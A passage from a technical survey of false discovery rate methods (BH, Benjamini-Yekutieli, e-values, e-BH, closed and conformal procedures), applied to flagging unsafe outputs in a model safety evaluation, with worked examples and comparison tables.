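The bound on P(FDP ≥ x) is useful in itself because it concerns single runs. With two-sided tests and α = 0.01, u is at most 0.027, so at most 5.4% of runs have at least half their flags wrong. Markov's inequality applied to the FDR bound would give a weaker limit of 25%. Wei developed the arguments with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and also formalised the bound in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

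The following table compares the bounds if nearly all nulls are true. The worst case for Gaussian tests lies somewhere between the lower and upper bounds:

| α | Two-sided, at least (Lei) | Two-sided, at most (Wei) | One-sided, at least (Lei) | One-sided, at most (Wei) | Any dependence, 10,000 tests (Benjamini-Yekutieli) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4% | 12.5% | 1.8% | 21.3% | 9.8% |
| 5% | 6.3% | 40.7% | 8.1% | 62.6% | 48.9% |
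| 10% | 12.1% | 62.6% | 15.2% | 87.5% | 97.9% |

For an evaluator who wants a guarantee, Benjamini and Yekutieli's older bound is usually better than Wei's. To guarantee an FDR of 5% with 10,000 two-sided tests, the evaluator has to run BH at about 0.0032 under Wei's bound, but only at 0.0051 under Benjamini and Yekutieli's. For this target, Wei's bound is better only above about 3.4 million tests.

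The wide gap between the upper and lower bounds suggests that both may be loose. Lei conjectures that, for small α, no Gaussian model gives a much higher false discovery rate than the models used to prove the lower bounds. Wei proves this for models with independent noise in which all the correlations come from a fixed number of shared factors.

Shang and Guo study tests in a sequence, such as successive turns of a conversation, where the correlation between two tests fades as the distance between them grows. The correlation can have either sign and need only fade slightly faster than 1/log(distance). They prove that the FDR is then at most α times a constant that doesn't depend on the number of tests, m. But the constant is large. In one of their two-sided examples, neighbouring tests have a correlation of at most 0.06, and tests 1,000 places apart at most 0.002. At α = 0.05, with nearly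 all nulls true, the constant is 14.6. The corresponding factor from Benjamini and Yekutieli, H_m = 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/m, is only 9.8 for 10,000 tests. Shang and Guo's bound is better only for much longer sequences, such as 100 million tests, where H_m is about 19.

*On the false discovery rate of one-sided p-values under Gaussian dependence* (Lyu and Wang, 2026) gives much tighter bounds, but only for special cases of one-sided tests. In one case, every true null has the statistic Z or −Z for the same random number Z, and each signal's p-value can be any monotone function of its own Gaussian variable. For α below 0.5, the FDR is then at most 1.134α. It can't exceed α with seven or fewer tests, but it can reach 1.05α with eight.

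In another case, all nulls are true and no two tests are positively correlated. A judge that divides a fixed number of points among the outputs could produce such correlations. At α = 0.05, the probability of any flag is at most 5.147%, whatever the number of tests, so negative correlation among the nulls does almost no harm here. The FDR inflation in Dobriban and Lei's constructions comes from signals that weaken as the nulls become more extreme.

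### Why BH usually does better than its worst case

Sun explains why the average FDP in real data tends to stay near or below the target, starting from the same equation as the proof of the 1995 guarantee. When BH flags anything, the FDP equals π₀α times a ratio, which is the share of true nulls with p-values at or below BH's cutoff τ, divided by τ. With uniform null p-values, this ratio averages exactly 1 at any cutoff fixed in advance, so the FDR can exceed π₀α only if BH's cutoff tends to fall where the ratio is high.

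When shared noise makes the nulls more spread out, more of them get small p-values, so BH usually flags more hypotheses and its cutoff loosens. The ratio is less inflated at a looser cutoff, which offsets part of the error. In Dobriban's example, the signals shrink at the same time, so the cutoff tightens and this offset doesn't occur.

BH can control the average false discovery proportion (FDP) even when the FDP varies widely between runs. In Sun's simulations with 10,000 tests and a typical correlation of 0.1, the average FDP was within about 1% of π₀α, but the FDP's standard deviation was 58% of π₀α. Sun also built 1,000 data sets from the expression of 10,000 genes in liver samples, adding signals to a random 10% of genes. The typical correlation was 0.28. With BH at 10%, the FDP averaged 8.0%, with a standard deviation of 12.8 percentage points.

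The equation can also be used to estimate the FDP of a particular run. An existing method called cashr estimates how correlated noise has distorted the nulls in a given data set, and Sun uses its result to estimate the ratio at τ. In the liver data, the estimates had a correlation of 0.96 with the true FDP, and their typical error was less than half the error from assuming that the FDP equals π₀α. The estimates tended to be too high. In the fifth of data sets with the highest FDP, the true FDP averaged 27% and the estimates averaged 34%. In a well-known set of leukaemia data, BH at 10% made 1,579 discoveries, and Sun's method estimates that 54% of them are false.

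Sun's liver simulations don't rule out the kind of failure that Dobriban found. They place the signals at random, as most simulations do, so the signals can't systematically move against the nulls. In a safety evaluation, signals might move this way if a judge gives tone more weight in some runs than in others. The extra weight could raise the scores of blunt but harmless answers and lower those of polite but harmful ones.

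### Applying the bounds to a safety evaluation

The Gaussian theorems apply to statistics such as a prompt's average score over many answers, but only as far as the normal approximation holds. With thousands of prompts, BH may use p-value cutoffs of 0.001 or lower, and the approximation is least reliable that far into the tails. The approximation could also be badly wrong if there are only a few answers per prompt, or if the judge gives almost all of them the same score.

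Conformal p-values are ranks, so these theorems don't cover them, but Su's step does. It works for any p-values, given a bound on how often BH would flag something when applied to the true nulls alone. If the null p-values are PRDS among themselves, BH at level t flags any of them with probability at most t, so u is π₀α. The p-values of the safe outputs meet this condition if those outputs are independent draws from the same distribution as the calibration set. The unsafe outputs can then depend on the safe ones and on the calibration set in any way, which the earlier proofs for BH didn't allow. For a 10% guarantee, the evaluator can run BH at about 0.020, whatever the number of outputs. That is twice the level that Benjamini and Yekutieli's bound permits for 10,000 outputs.

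Su's bound doesn't apply if the safe outputs depend on one another in ways that break PRDS. If each p-value is valid on its own, the evaluator can use the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction instead.

Shang and Guo note that conditional calibration, which Fithian and Lei introduced in 2022, restores exact FDR control when the dependence is known. It gives each test its own cutoff, then tightens or loosens that cutoff until the test's expected contribution to the FDR, computed from the known dependence, is within its share of α. For Gaussian tests on 10,000 prompts, the evaluator could need to know roughly 50 million correlations, unless they can be derived from a simpler model of how the prompts are related.

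## E-values and the e-BH procedure

The Benjamini-Yekutieli correction controls the FDR under arbitrary dependence, but with 10,000 outputs the evaluator has to run BH at about a tenth of the target level. E-values are an alternative. An e-value is a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true, so a large e-value is evidence against the null. The e-BH procedure, which is much like BH, uses e-values to decide which outputs to flag and controls the FDR without any assumption about dependence.

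### Bets and likelihood ratios

*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) explains e-values through betting. Before seeing the data, a sceptic pays $1 for a ticket that pays out the e-value in dollars. If the null is true, the average payout is at most $1. A payout of $50 therefore means that either the sceptic got lucky or the null is false.

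The standard example of such a bet is a likelihood ratio, the probability of an observation under an alternative divided by its probability under the null. Suppose a judge rates outputs as low, medium or high risk:

| Rating | Share of safe outputs | Share of unsafe outputs | E-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 20% | 0.22 |
| Medium | 9% | 30% | 3.33 |
| High | 1% | 50% | 50 |

For a safe output, the e-value averages 0.90 × 0.22 + 0.09 × 3.33 + 0.01 × 50 = 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1. The three terms are the shares in the unsafe column, so they add up to 1 whatever those shares are. The evaluator can therefore guess the unsafe column, and the e-values remain valid as long as the safe column is right. A bad guess reduces power because it produces smaller e-values for unsafe outputs.

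By Markov's inequality, an e-value reaches 1/α with probability at most α under the null, so its reciprocal is a valid p-value, though usually a weak one. For example, a high rating has an e-value of 50, which gives a p-value of 0.02, while the safe column gives a p-value of 0.01 directly.

E-values can require less knowledge of dependence than p-values. Suppose the null hypothesis is that each answer to a prompt has at most a 2% chance of being unsafe, and 3 of 20 answers are unsafe. If the answers were independent, a binomial test would give a p-value of 0.007. But the observed rate divided by the permitted rate, 15%/2% = 7.5, is an e-value however the answers depend on one another. Wang and Ramdas (2021), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, give this construction as one reason to prefer e-values when dependence is unknown.

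### The e-BH procedure

Wang and Ramdas also introduced the e-BH procedure. It sorts the m e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest k for which the kth largest e-value is at least m/(αk), and flags the k outputs with the largest e-values. With ten outputs and α = 0.1, the thresholds are 100/k:

| Rank k | E-value | Threshold m/(αk) | Large enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 100 | yes |
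| 2 | 60 | 50 | yes |
| 3 | 40 | 33.3 | yes |
| 4 | 20 | 25 | no |
| 5 | 8 | 20 | no |
| 6 to 10 | all 1 | 16.7 to 10 | no |

The procedure flags three outputs. Applying BH to the p-values 1/e would flag the same three, since e ≥ m/(αk) is equivalent to 1/e ≤ αk/m. But an evaluator who saw only those p-values and knew nothing about their dependence would need the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction. With ten outputs, its cutoffs are 2.93 times as strict, so none of the p-values would pass.

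### Why dependence does not matter

The proof takes a few lines. Suppose e-BH makes R flags. Every flagged output has an e-value of at least m/(αR), which rearranges to

1/R ≤ αe/m

Each wrong flag adds 1/R to the FDP, and therefore at most αe/m. Adding the same amount for the safe outputs that escaped a flag can only raise the total, so

FDP ≤ (α/m) × (sum of the e-values of all safe outputs)

The e-value of each of the m₀ safe outputs has expected value at most 1, so the expected value of the right side is at most αm₀/m, and the FDR is at most π₀α. This holds under any dependence between the e-values, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values.

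The same argument fails for BH because its cutoff is random. If BH makes R flags, its cutoff is c = αR/m, and each wrong flag adds 1/R = (α/m) × 1/c to the FDP. Each safe output therefore adds α/m times a quantity that equals 1/c if its p-value is at most c, and 0 otherwise. This quantity has a mean of at most 1 when the cutoff is fixed in advance, but BH's cutoff depends on all the p-values. Under some kinds of dependence, the cutoff tends to fall just above the p-value of a safe output. The quantity is then close to 1/p, which has an infinite mean when p is uniform. Because BH has only m possible cutoffs, the quantity's mean is at most the Benjamini-Yekutieli factor H_m, and under PRDS it is at most 1.

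For e-BH, the corresponding quantity equals the threshold t if the e-value is at least t, and 0 otherwise. It never exceeds the e-value, whatever the value of t, so its mean is at most 1.

The proof doesn't require e-BH to pick the largest possible k, so the evaluator can flag any R outputs whose e-values are all at least m/(αR), even after looking at the results. For example, an evaluator who screens 10,000 outputs at α = 0.1 and then decides to report only those about weapons can flag 200 of them if each has an e-value of at least 500. With p-values, choosing outputs this way can weaken the guarantee from 10% to 33%, according to a result of Su that Wang and Ramdas cite.

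The bound π₀α can't be improved without further information. Suppose all outputs are safe, so π₀ = 1, and their e-values are all 10 with probability 10% and all 0 otherwise. Each e-value has a mean of 1, and e-BH with α = 0.1 flags the entire batch in 10% of runs. The FDR is therefore exactly 10%, but as with BH, the proportion of false flags in a single run can be far higher.

### The mean still has to be right

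The e-BH procedure does require the e-value of each safe output to average at most 1. Suppose the new prompts are unusual and the judge rates 2% of safe outputs as high risk instead of 1%, with 89% rated low. The e-values in the rating example then average about 1.5 for safe outputs, and the FDR bound at α = 0.1 rises to 15%.

If null e-values have means of at most 1 + ε, the FDR is at most α(1 + ε). Wang and Ramdas know of no equally simple result for BH. But ε can be large, because much of an e-value's mean comes from rare, high values. In the rating example, half of the mean comes from the 1% of safe outputs that the judge rates as high risk. An evaluator who estimates that 1% from 1,000 safe outputs will see about 10 high ratings, give or take 3, so the e-value of 50 could easily be off by a third. Conformal e-values avoid this problem by making the calibration sample part of the statistic.

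Errors that the judge repeats across many prompts therefore do not break the guarantee, as long as the mean e-value of each safe output stays at or below 1. If the judge is harsh in some runs and lenient in others, but gives high ratings to 1% of safe outputs on average across runs, the FDR stays within its bound. If the evaluator measured the 1% when the judge was unusually lenient, the true average is higher and the guarantee no longer holds.

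### Turning p-values into e-values

An evaluator who has only p-values can convert them with a calibrator, a decreasing function f whose integral from 0 to 1 is at most 1. If p is uniform under the null, that integral is the mean of f(p), so f(p) is an e-value. The function 1/p doesn't qualify because its integral is infinite. A common family of calibrators is

e = κp^(κ−1)

for some κ between 0 and 1, which the evaluator has to choose in advance. With κ = 1/2, the e-value is 1/(2√p), and a p-value of 0.001 becomes only 15.8. That isn't enough to reject even a single hypothesis at the 5% level, which takes an e-value of 20. The best κ for a p-value of 0.001 is about 0.14, and it gives 53.

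The loss is severe in a large screening. To flag 100 of 10,000 outputs at α = 0.1, e-BH needs 100 e-values of at least 1,000. The table shows how small the p-values have to be:

| Procedure | Largest p-value allowed | Dependence allowed |
|---|---|---|
| BH | 0.001 | PRDS |
| Benjamini-Yekutieli | 0.0001 | any |
| e-BH with κ = 0.1 | 0.000036 | any |
| e-BH with κ = 1/2 | 0.00000025 | any |
| e-BH with an all-or-nothing bet at 0.001 | 0.001 | any |

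The all-or-nothing bet in the last row gives an e-value of 1,000 if the p-value is at most 0.001 and 0 otherwise. It matches BH's cutoff for 100 flags and works under any dependence, but the evaluator has to guess the number of flags beforehand. If only 99 outputs have p-values of at most 0.001, e-BH flags none of them. If 300 do, e-BH flags all 300, but BH could have used a looser cutoff and might have flagged more.

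The Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure hedges this bet over every possible number of flags. It is the same as e-BH with a particular calibrator, as Wang and Ramdas show. Divide the range from 0 to α/H_m into m equal intervals, and give a p-value in the jth interval an e-value of m/(αj). Each interval has width α/(mH_m), so the mean is

(1/H_m) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m) = 1

An e-value built this way is at least m/(αk) exactly when the p-value is at most αk/(mH_m), the Benjamini-Yekutieli cutoff. With the wider intervals of plain BH, the e-value's mean would be H_m instead of 1.

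### Compound e-values

The proof for e-BH used only the sum of the e-values' means over the safe outputs. If that sum is at most m, the FDR is at most α, even if some of those means are well above 1. Ignatiadis, Wang and Ramdas (2024), in *Asymptotic and compound e-values*, use the term "compound e-values" for statistics that meet this condition.

For example, an evaluator who expects most failures among 2,000 risky prompts could multiply those prompts' e-values by 3 and the e-values of the other 8,000 prompts by 0.5. The weights add up to 10,000, the total number of prompts, so the weighted e-values are compound e-values, provided that the evaluator chose the weights without looking at the data.

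Compound e-values also help when a judge scores some topics more harshly than others. In the earlier list of medical and cooking prompts, suppose each topic makes up half the list, and the e-values have a mean of 1.5 for safe medical answers and 0.5 for safe cooking answers. Summed over all the safe answers, these means total at most m, so e-BH keeps the FDR within α under any dependence. Barber and Samworth's bound for BH with compound p-values, by contrast, exceeds α even under independence.

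BH can be written as a special case of e-BH. If BH flags R outputs, each flagged output gets an e-value of m/(αR) and every other output gets 0. The null e-values then add up to (m/α) × FDP, so their means add up to at most m whenever BH controls the FDR. Running e-BH on these values gives the same flags, because R of them lie exactly at the threshold m/(αR). The textbook *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) proves that this construction works for any procedure that controls the FDR, and Ignatiadis and colleagues conclude that every such procedure is e-BH applied to some compound e-values. BH still needs its assumptions, because without PRDS or a similar condition, the null means of these e-values can add up to more than m.

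*Tiny but uniform improvements of adaptive BH procedures via compound e-values* (2026) uses compound e-values to refine procedures such as BH with Storey's correction, though the gains are tiny.

### Why e-BH has low power

The inequality 1/R ≤ αe/m in the proof is loose, so the FDR of e-BH is much lower than the permitted level α. The two sides are equal only when an e-value is exactly at the threshold. The bound also includes the e-values of safe outputs that e-BH doesn't flag, even though these outputs add nothing to the FDR. In simulations, Lee and Ren (2024), in *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration*, found that the FDR of e-BH was close to zero when the target was 5%.

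The simulations had 100 test statistics, each with variance 1, and 10 of the means were above zero. The e-value was the likelihood ratio for a mean of a against a mean of 0, which is exp(aZ − a²/2) for a statistic Z. With a = 1, e-BH found almost none of the signals, even strong ones. To flag all ten, it needs each of their e-values to be at least 200, which requires a Z of at least about 5.8. BH would flag all ten if each Z were at least about 2.6.

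Coarse scores add to the problem. The largest e-value in the rating example is 50. In a batch of 10,000 outputs at α = 0.1, e-BH therefore flags nothing unless at least 2,000 outputs have high ratings, while BH would need 1,000.

### Boosting with a known null distribution

E-BH compares e-values only with the thresholds m/α, m/(2α), ..., 1/α. An e-value between two thresholds therefore has the same effect as one at the lower threshold, and an e-value below 1/α has the same effect as 0. Wang and Ramdas use this to multiply e-values by a factor b, chosen so that the null mean is still at most 1 after each boosted e-value is rounded down to a threshold or to 0. Rounding doesn't change which outputs are flagged, so the FDR guarantee also holds for the boosted e-values.

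The calculation requires the null distribution of the e-value, but not its dependence on the others. If the e-values are known to be PRDS, a larger factor is valid. For α = 0.05, Wang and Ramdas give these factors:

| E-value | Factor under any dependence | Factor under PRDS |
|---|---|---|
| 1/(2√p) | 6.32 | 8.94 |
| Likelihood ratio for a mean of 3 | 1.37 | 7.88 |
| Likelihood ratio for a mean of 4 | 1.11 | 10.31 |

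Under arbitrary dependence, boosting helps a calibrated p-value much more than a likelihood ratio for a strong signal. The boosting factors under PRDS are larger, but an evaluator who can assume PRDS can usually run BH instead. Even with a factor of 8.94, e-BH with calibrated p-values flags k outputs only if their p-values are at most α(k/m)², while BH requires at most αk/m. If 1% of outputs are flagged, BH's cutoff is 100 times larger.

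Shen, Liu and colleagues (October 2026), in *Improved E-Value Thresholds with Applications to Multiple and Sequential Testing*, need only partial knowledge of the null distribution. In the worst case for Markov's inequality, the e-value equals 1/α with probability α and is otherwise 0. If the null distribution has a density whose slope never exceeds a known limit L, that case is impossible, because the small e-values have to spread out above 0. They then use up some of the mean, which leaves less for large e-values. For L of at least 4/9, Shen and colleagues show that the threshold for a single test can fall from 1/α to

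(1/α) × (1 − √2(1 − α)^(3/2)/(3√L))

With α = 0.05, this lowers the threshold from 20 to 11.3 if L = 1, but only to 19.1 if L = 100. For e-BH under arbitrary dependence, the method discards e-values below the new threshold and divides the rest by the factor in brackets, which multiplies them by 1.77 if L = 1. A slightly stronger version changes the e-BH thresholds directly, but it requires independence.

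Many natural e-values don't benefit. The ratings have no density, and the density of 1/(2√p) jumps at 1/2. The likelihood ratio for a mean of 3 has a density with a bounded slope, but that density rises so steeply near 0 that the threshold would fall by less than 0.01%.

### Conditional calibration

Lee and Ren also use knowledge of the dependence. They start from the fact that e-BH would flag the same outputs if every flagged e-value were m/(αR) and all others were 0. These simplified e-values usually have null means far below 1, so they can be raised without pushing those means above 1.

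For each test j, the method needs a statistic S_j that captures everything unknown about the other tests, so that a computer can simulate all the e-values given S_j under the null. In the Gaussian case, S_j is the part of the other test statistics that is uncorrelated with the jth. The method then works as follows:

1. Simulate many sets of e-values given S_j, and run e-BH on each.
2. Let R_j be the number of flags if output j counts as flagged, and consider an e-value that pays m/(αR_j) when c times the original e-value reaches that amount, and 0 otherwise.
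3. Find the largest c for which this new e-value has no higher a mean than the original, given S_j.
4. Compute the new e-values for the real data with these values of c, and run e-BH on them.

The new e-values are valid because their means can't exceed those of the originals. Lee and Ren prove that the method flags everything e-BH flags, and possibly more. In their simulations, it recovered much of the power that e-BH had lost relative to BH, especially when a = 1. They accepted an FDR bound of 5.5% instead of 5% to allow for simulation error, but the actual FDR stayed below 5%.

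This method, like the Fithian and Lei method it adapts, requires the evaluator to know how the tests depend on one another. Sun, Cai and Zhong (2025) also point out in *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* that suitable statistics S_j can be hard to derive for some widely used procedures. Lee and Ren do have a version for conformal selection.

### Closed e-BH

The e-BH procedure can also be improved without any further information, as Xu, Fischer and Ramdas (2025), in *Bringing closure to FDR control*, found. Their closed e-BH procedure considers every set S of outputs that might be the safe ones. If S were the true set of safe outputs, a proposed set of flags would have a certain FDP. The procedure accepts the flags if, for every S,

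FDP if S is the safe set ≤ α × (average e-value in S)

This must hold for the actual set of safe outputs, so the FDP is at most α times the average of their e-values. That average is itself an e-value under any dependence, so its expected value is at most 1 and the FDR is at most α.

In the example with ten outputs, closed e-BH flags five outputs instead of three. The condition is tightest for the set of six outputs containing the one with an e-value of 8 and the five with e-values of 1. If only those six were safe, one of the five flags would be wrong and the FDP would be 0.2. Their average e-value is 13/6, and 0.1 × 13/6 is about 0.217, just above 0.2. If all ten outputs were safe, the FDP would be 1, but the average e-value is 25.3, so the condition holds easily.

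The gain is large here because half the outputs have substantial e-values and the others have e-values of 1 rather than 0. Suppose instead that an evaluator wants to flag 100 of 10,000 outputs and the other 9,900 have e-values of 0. Closed e-BH then requires every flagged output to have an e-value of at least 990, while e-BH requires 1,000. Closed e-BH therefore barely improves on e-BH when the model is mostly safe and the judge clearly separates safe outputs from unsafe ones. Closed e-BH also takes longer to run. Xu, Fischer and Ramdas's algorithm avoids checking every set individually, but its running time grows with the cube of m.

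An evaluator can choose any of the accepted sets of flags after seeing the data, because the bound on the FDP holds for all of them at once. Xu, Solari and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control*, prove that every procedure that controls the FDR fits this scheme, with some choice of e-value for each set S. They use the scheme to improve the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure by adapting its calibrator to the size of each set.

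### Closed BH

Xu and colleagues could not find a substantial improvement of BH. Goeman found one in June 2026, which he calls closed BH. It never flags fewer cases than BH. For each set S, Goeman picks a cutoff a that depends on the size of S and on the data. Every p-value in S that is at most a counts as 1/a, the others count as 0, and the average is the e-value for S. Under PRDS, this e-value has mean at most 1 when S is the set of true nulls. Closed BH therefore controls the false discovery rate for conformal p-values whenever they are PRDS.

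The method takes advantage of p-values that are smaller than BH requires. One of Goeman's examples has seven tests, with p-values of 0.029, 0.029, 0.058, 0.058, 0.1, 0.19 and 0.2. At α = 0.1, BH flags two and closed BH flags six. One of the six has a p-value of 0.19, well above α, and closed BH can flag it because of the five smaller p-values.

On three data sets that statisticians often use as examples, the two closed procedures made the following numbers of discoveries at α = 0.1:

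| Data set | Tests | Benjamini-Yekutieli | Closed version | BH | Closed BH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fdrtool example | 4,289 | 225 | 275 | 1,139 | 1,214 |
| Van de Vijver | 4,919 | 779 | 866 | 1,728 | 1,856 |
| Golub | 7,128 | 743 | 799 | 1,605 | 1,688 |

The closed version of Benjamini-Yekutieli makes 8% to 22% more discoveries than the original. It still makes at most about half as many as BH because it allows any dependence.

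PRDS is sufficient for closed BH to control the FDR, but not necessary. The proof works as long as the e-value for the set of true nulls has a mean of at most 1, and if the mean is γ, the FDR is at most γα. Goeman estimated this mean in simulations with 200 equally correlated Gaussian tests. In two-sided tests, which aren't PRDS, the mean sometimes exceeded 1 but never 1.1, so with α = 0.05 the FDR could be at most about 0.055, and the actual FDR stayed below 0.05. Every signal in these simulations had the same strength, so they don't cover the finely tuned cases in which Dobriban and Lei showed that BH can fail.

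The gains from closed BH, like those from closed e-BH, depend on having many flags. With fewer than √m flags, closed BH does no better than BH run at level αm/(m − 1). For 10,000 outputs and α = 0.1, that level is 0.10001, so an evaluator who expects fewer than 100 flags gains practically nothing from closed BH.

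## Combining dependent evidence about the same output

The e-BH procedure takes one e-value per output, but an evaluator often has several pieces of evidence about each one. Several judges may score the output, one judge may score it repeatedly, or the evaluator may rank it against several random calibration sets. These results are rarely independent, because they all concern the same text.

### Averaging and multiplying e-values

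The average of several e-values is also an e-value, no matter how they depend on one another, because the mean of an average is the average of the means. In the earlier rating example, low, medium and high ratings gave e-values of 0.22, 3.33 and 50. If five judges rate an output high, high, medium, medium and low, its combined e-value is 21.4. The evaluator can also use a weighted average if the weights are chosen in advance.

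Vovk and Wang (2019), in *E-values*, prove that no valid rule that treats the judges alike can give a higher result than the average, except where that result is at most 1 and therefore useless as evidence. Suppose a rule turns e-values of 30 and 10 from two judges into a number above their average of 20. A safe output could get these two e-values, in random order, with probability 1/20, and otherwise get 0 from both judges. Each judge's e-value would then have a mean of 1/20 × 20 = 1, so both would be valid. But the rule's result would have a mean above 1, so it wouldn't be an e-value.

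Multiplying e-values can give much stronger evidence than averaging them. Five e-values of 4 have an average of 4 and a product of 1,024. In betting terms, averaging splits the initial dollar between five bets, while multiplying stakes the winnings of each bet on the next. If the e-values are independent, their product is also an e-value, and Vovk and Wang show that no valid rule gives a larger value when all the e-values are at least 1.

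Without independence, the product may not be a valid e-value. If two judges always give the same rating, the product is 2,500 for the 1% of safe outputs that both rate high, and its mean for safe outputs is about 26 instead of 1.

A product of e-values is also valid if each new e-value has a mean of at most 1 given all the earlier results. Suppose a cheap judge rates an output high, and the evaluator then asks a more expensive one. If the second judge gives a high rating to 60% of the safe outputs that the first rated high, the e-value for its high rating can be at most 1/0.6 = 1.67. The product is then at most 83, not 2,500. To use this method, the evaluator has to know how the second judge rates safe outputs that the first rated high, which takes far more labelled data than calibrating each judge separately.

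### Merging p-values

*Merging sequential e-values via martingales* (2020) points out that the difficulty is reversed for p-values, which are easy to merge when independent and hard to merge when arbitrarily dependent.

The average of two p-values is not always a valid p-value. Suppose the first p-value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The second is 0.1 minus the first when the first is below 0.1, and equal to the first otherwise. The second is then also uniformly distributed, but the average is exactly 0.05 in 10% of runs. A valid p-value can be 0.05 or lower in at most 5% of runs.

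Doubling the average always fixes the problem. To show this at the 10% level, we can convert each p-value p into an e-value equal to 20(1 − 10p) if p is below 0.1, and 0 otherwise. If the p-values average 0.05 or less, these e-values average at least 20 × (1 − 0.5) = 10. Under the null, the e-values average 10 or more with probability at most 10%. The same argument works at every level.

Vovk and Wang (2012), in *Combining p-values via averaging*, list other rules that work under any dependence. Applied to five p-values of 0.002, 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.2, they give these results:

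| Rule for K = 5 p-values | Merged p-value |
|---|---|
| Bonferroni: smallest × 5 | 0.010 |
| Hommel: smallest value of (5/k) × kth smallest p-value, × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/5) | 0.023 |
| Harmonic mean × e log 5 | 0.032 |
| Median × 5/3 | 0.033 |
| Geometric mean × e | 0.054 |
| Arithmetic mean × 2 | 0.109 |

Bonferroni does best here because one p-value is much smaller than the others. If all five were 0.02, Bonferroni would give 0.1 and the doubled mean would give 0.04. The evaluator has to choose the rule before seeing the p-values.

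Repeated runs of one judge, or repeated random splits of the same data, produce exchangeable p-values, which allow a better rule. According to a table in *Hypothesis testing with e-values*, the evaluator can average the first p-value, the first two, the first three and so on, and double the smallest of these averages. Another option replaces the factor of 2 with 2/(2 − U), where U is a random number between 0 and 1, and is valid under any dependence.

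After merging, the evaluator still has to apply BH to the p-values of all the outputs. The theorem that justifies BH for conformal p-values covers a single score and a single calibration set. Without a similar result for merged p-values, the evaluator also needs the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction. The evaluator can apply e-BH to averaged e-values without any such correction.

### Why calibrators fail for conformal p-values

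Converting each judge's conformal p-value into an e-value with a calibrator and then averaging can produce e-values too small for e-BH to flag anything. With n = 999, no conformal p-value is below 0.001, so the calibrator with κ = 1/2 gives e-values of at most 15.8. For 10,000 outputs and α = 0.1, e-BH needs k e-values of at least 100,000/k to flag k outputs, so it flags either nothing or at least 6,325 outputs. Averaging over more judges doesn't help, since an average can't exceed its largest member.

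Other calibrators do somewhat better:

| Calibrator | Largest e-value with n = 999 | Fewest flags e-BH can make |
|---|---|---|
| κ = 1/2 | 15.8 | 6,325 |
| Average over all κ from 0 to 1 | 20.8 | 4,810 |
| 1/√p − 1 | 30.6 | 3,266 |
| κ = 0.145, the best choice for p = 0.001 | 53.3 | 1,878 |
| Upper limit for any calibrator, 1/p | 1,000 | 100 |

Vovk and Wang show that a calibrator can reach the limit of 1/p at a given p only if it returns zero for every larger p-value. *Derandomized novelty detection with FDR control via conformal e-values* (Bashari, Epstein and colleagues, 2023) reports that several calibrators had almost no power in simulations with 1,000 calibration cases and 1,000 new ones.

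### A conformal e-value built from the whole batch

Bashari and colleagues avoid the problem by letting the data choose the all-or-nothing bet. For a score cutoff t, let C and R again be the numbers of calibration and new outputs that score at least t. The evaluator fixes a level α₀ in advance and finds the lowest t at which

(m/n) × C/R ≤ α₀

An output that scores below t gets an e-value of 0. Every other output gets

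e = (n + 1)/(1 + C)

If V safe outputs score at least t, the e-values of all safe outputs sum to (n + 1) × V/(1 + C). By the martingale proof for BH, V/(1 + C) has a mean of at most m₀/(n + 1) at a cutoff chosen this way. The expected sum is therefore at most m₀, the number of safe outputs, which is enough for e-BH to control the FDR.

Bashari and colleagues state a weaker result, that the expected sum is at most m, and say that a safe output's e-value may have a mean above 1. But their proof implies that each safe output's e-value has a mean of at most 1. They assume that the safe new outputs and the reference outputs are exchangeable given the unsafe ones, so the safe outputs' e-values all have the same mean, and these m₀ means add up to at most m₀.

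Suppose there are 999 calibration outputs, 100 of 10,000 new outputs score higher than all of them, and the cutoff falls just below those 100. Each of the 100 gets an e-value of 1,000, the minimum for e-BH to flag 100 outputs at α = 0.1. If the evaluator chooses the cutoff with the BH rule, which uses (1 + C)/(n + 1) instead of C/n, and sets α₀ = α, e-BH flags the same outputs as BH. Lee and colleagues start from this equivalence to develop their own e-values.

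### Averaging over random splits

For a single calibration set, conformal e-values offer no advantage over BH. Bashari and colleagues designed them for detectors that need training. An evaluator who trains a detector on a random half of the safe reference outputs and calibrates it on the other half may flag different outputs if the split changes. Their method repeats the analysis with K splits, averages each output's K e-values and runs e-BH on the averages.

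They set α₀ to α/10. With α₀ = α, an output's e-value in each split would be close to the minimum that e-BH requires, and a 0 in a single split could pull the average below that minimum. A smaller α₀ gives larger e-values to fewer outputs, so an output can miss the cutoff in some splits and still be flagged.

Their main simulations used 1,000 new cases, 10% of them outliers, with a target FDR of 10% and K = 10. They analysed the same data 100 times to see how much the flags changed. Averaging gave more consistent flags than AdaDetect, the single-split method from Marandon and colleagues, at every signal strength. It could also find more outliers, with a lower share of wrong flags, when the outliers were easy to recognise, but it found fewer when they were hard to recognise. Increasing K made the flags more stable but could reduce power when signals were weak.

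On four real data sets with 10% outliers, the averaged version of AdaDetect had about the same power as the original, and its flags were much more stable. But Bashari and colleagues warn that their method can lose power when few discoveries are expected, as is usual when screening a mostly safe model. Lee and colleagues explain that some splits give an output an e-value of 0, so averaging weakens the evidence for all but the clearest outliers.

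The loss can be total if the calibration set is small. To flag 100 of 10,000 outputs at α = 0.1, e-BH requires each of the 100 to have an average e-value of at least 1,000. With 999 calibration outputs, 1,000 is the largest possible e-value, so each of the 100 has to outscore the entire calibration set in every split. An output that fails to do so in one split out of ten averages at most 900, and e-BH could flag it only if it flagged at least 112 outputs in total. With 9,999 calibration outputs, an e-value can reach 10,000, so an output could fail in nine splits out of ten and still average 1,000.

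Lee and colleagues avoid random splits by using all the reference outputs for both training and calibration. In their experiments, which included detecting malicious prompts, this method could achieve high power even with few reference outputs.

### Choosing α after seeing the flags

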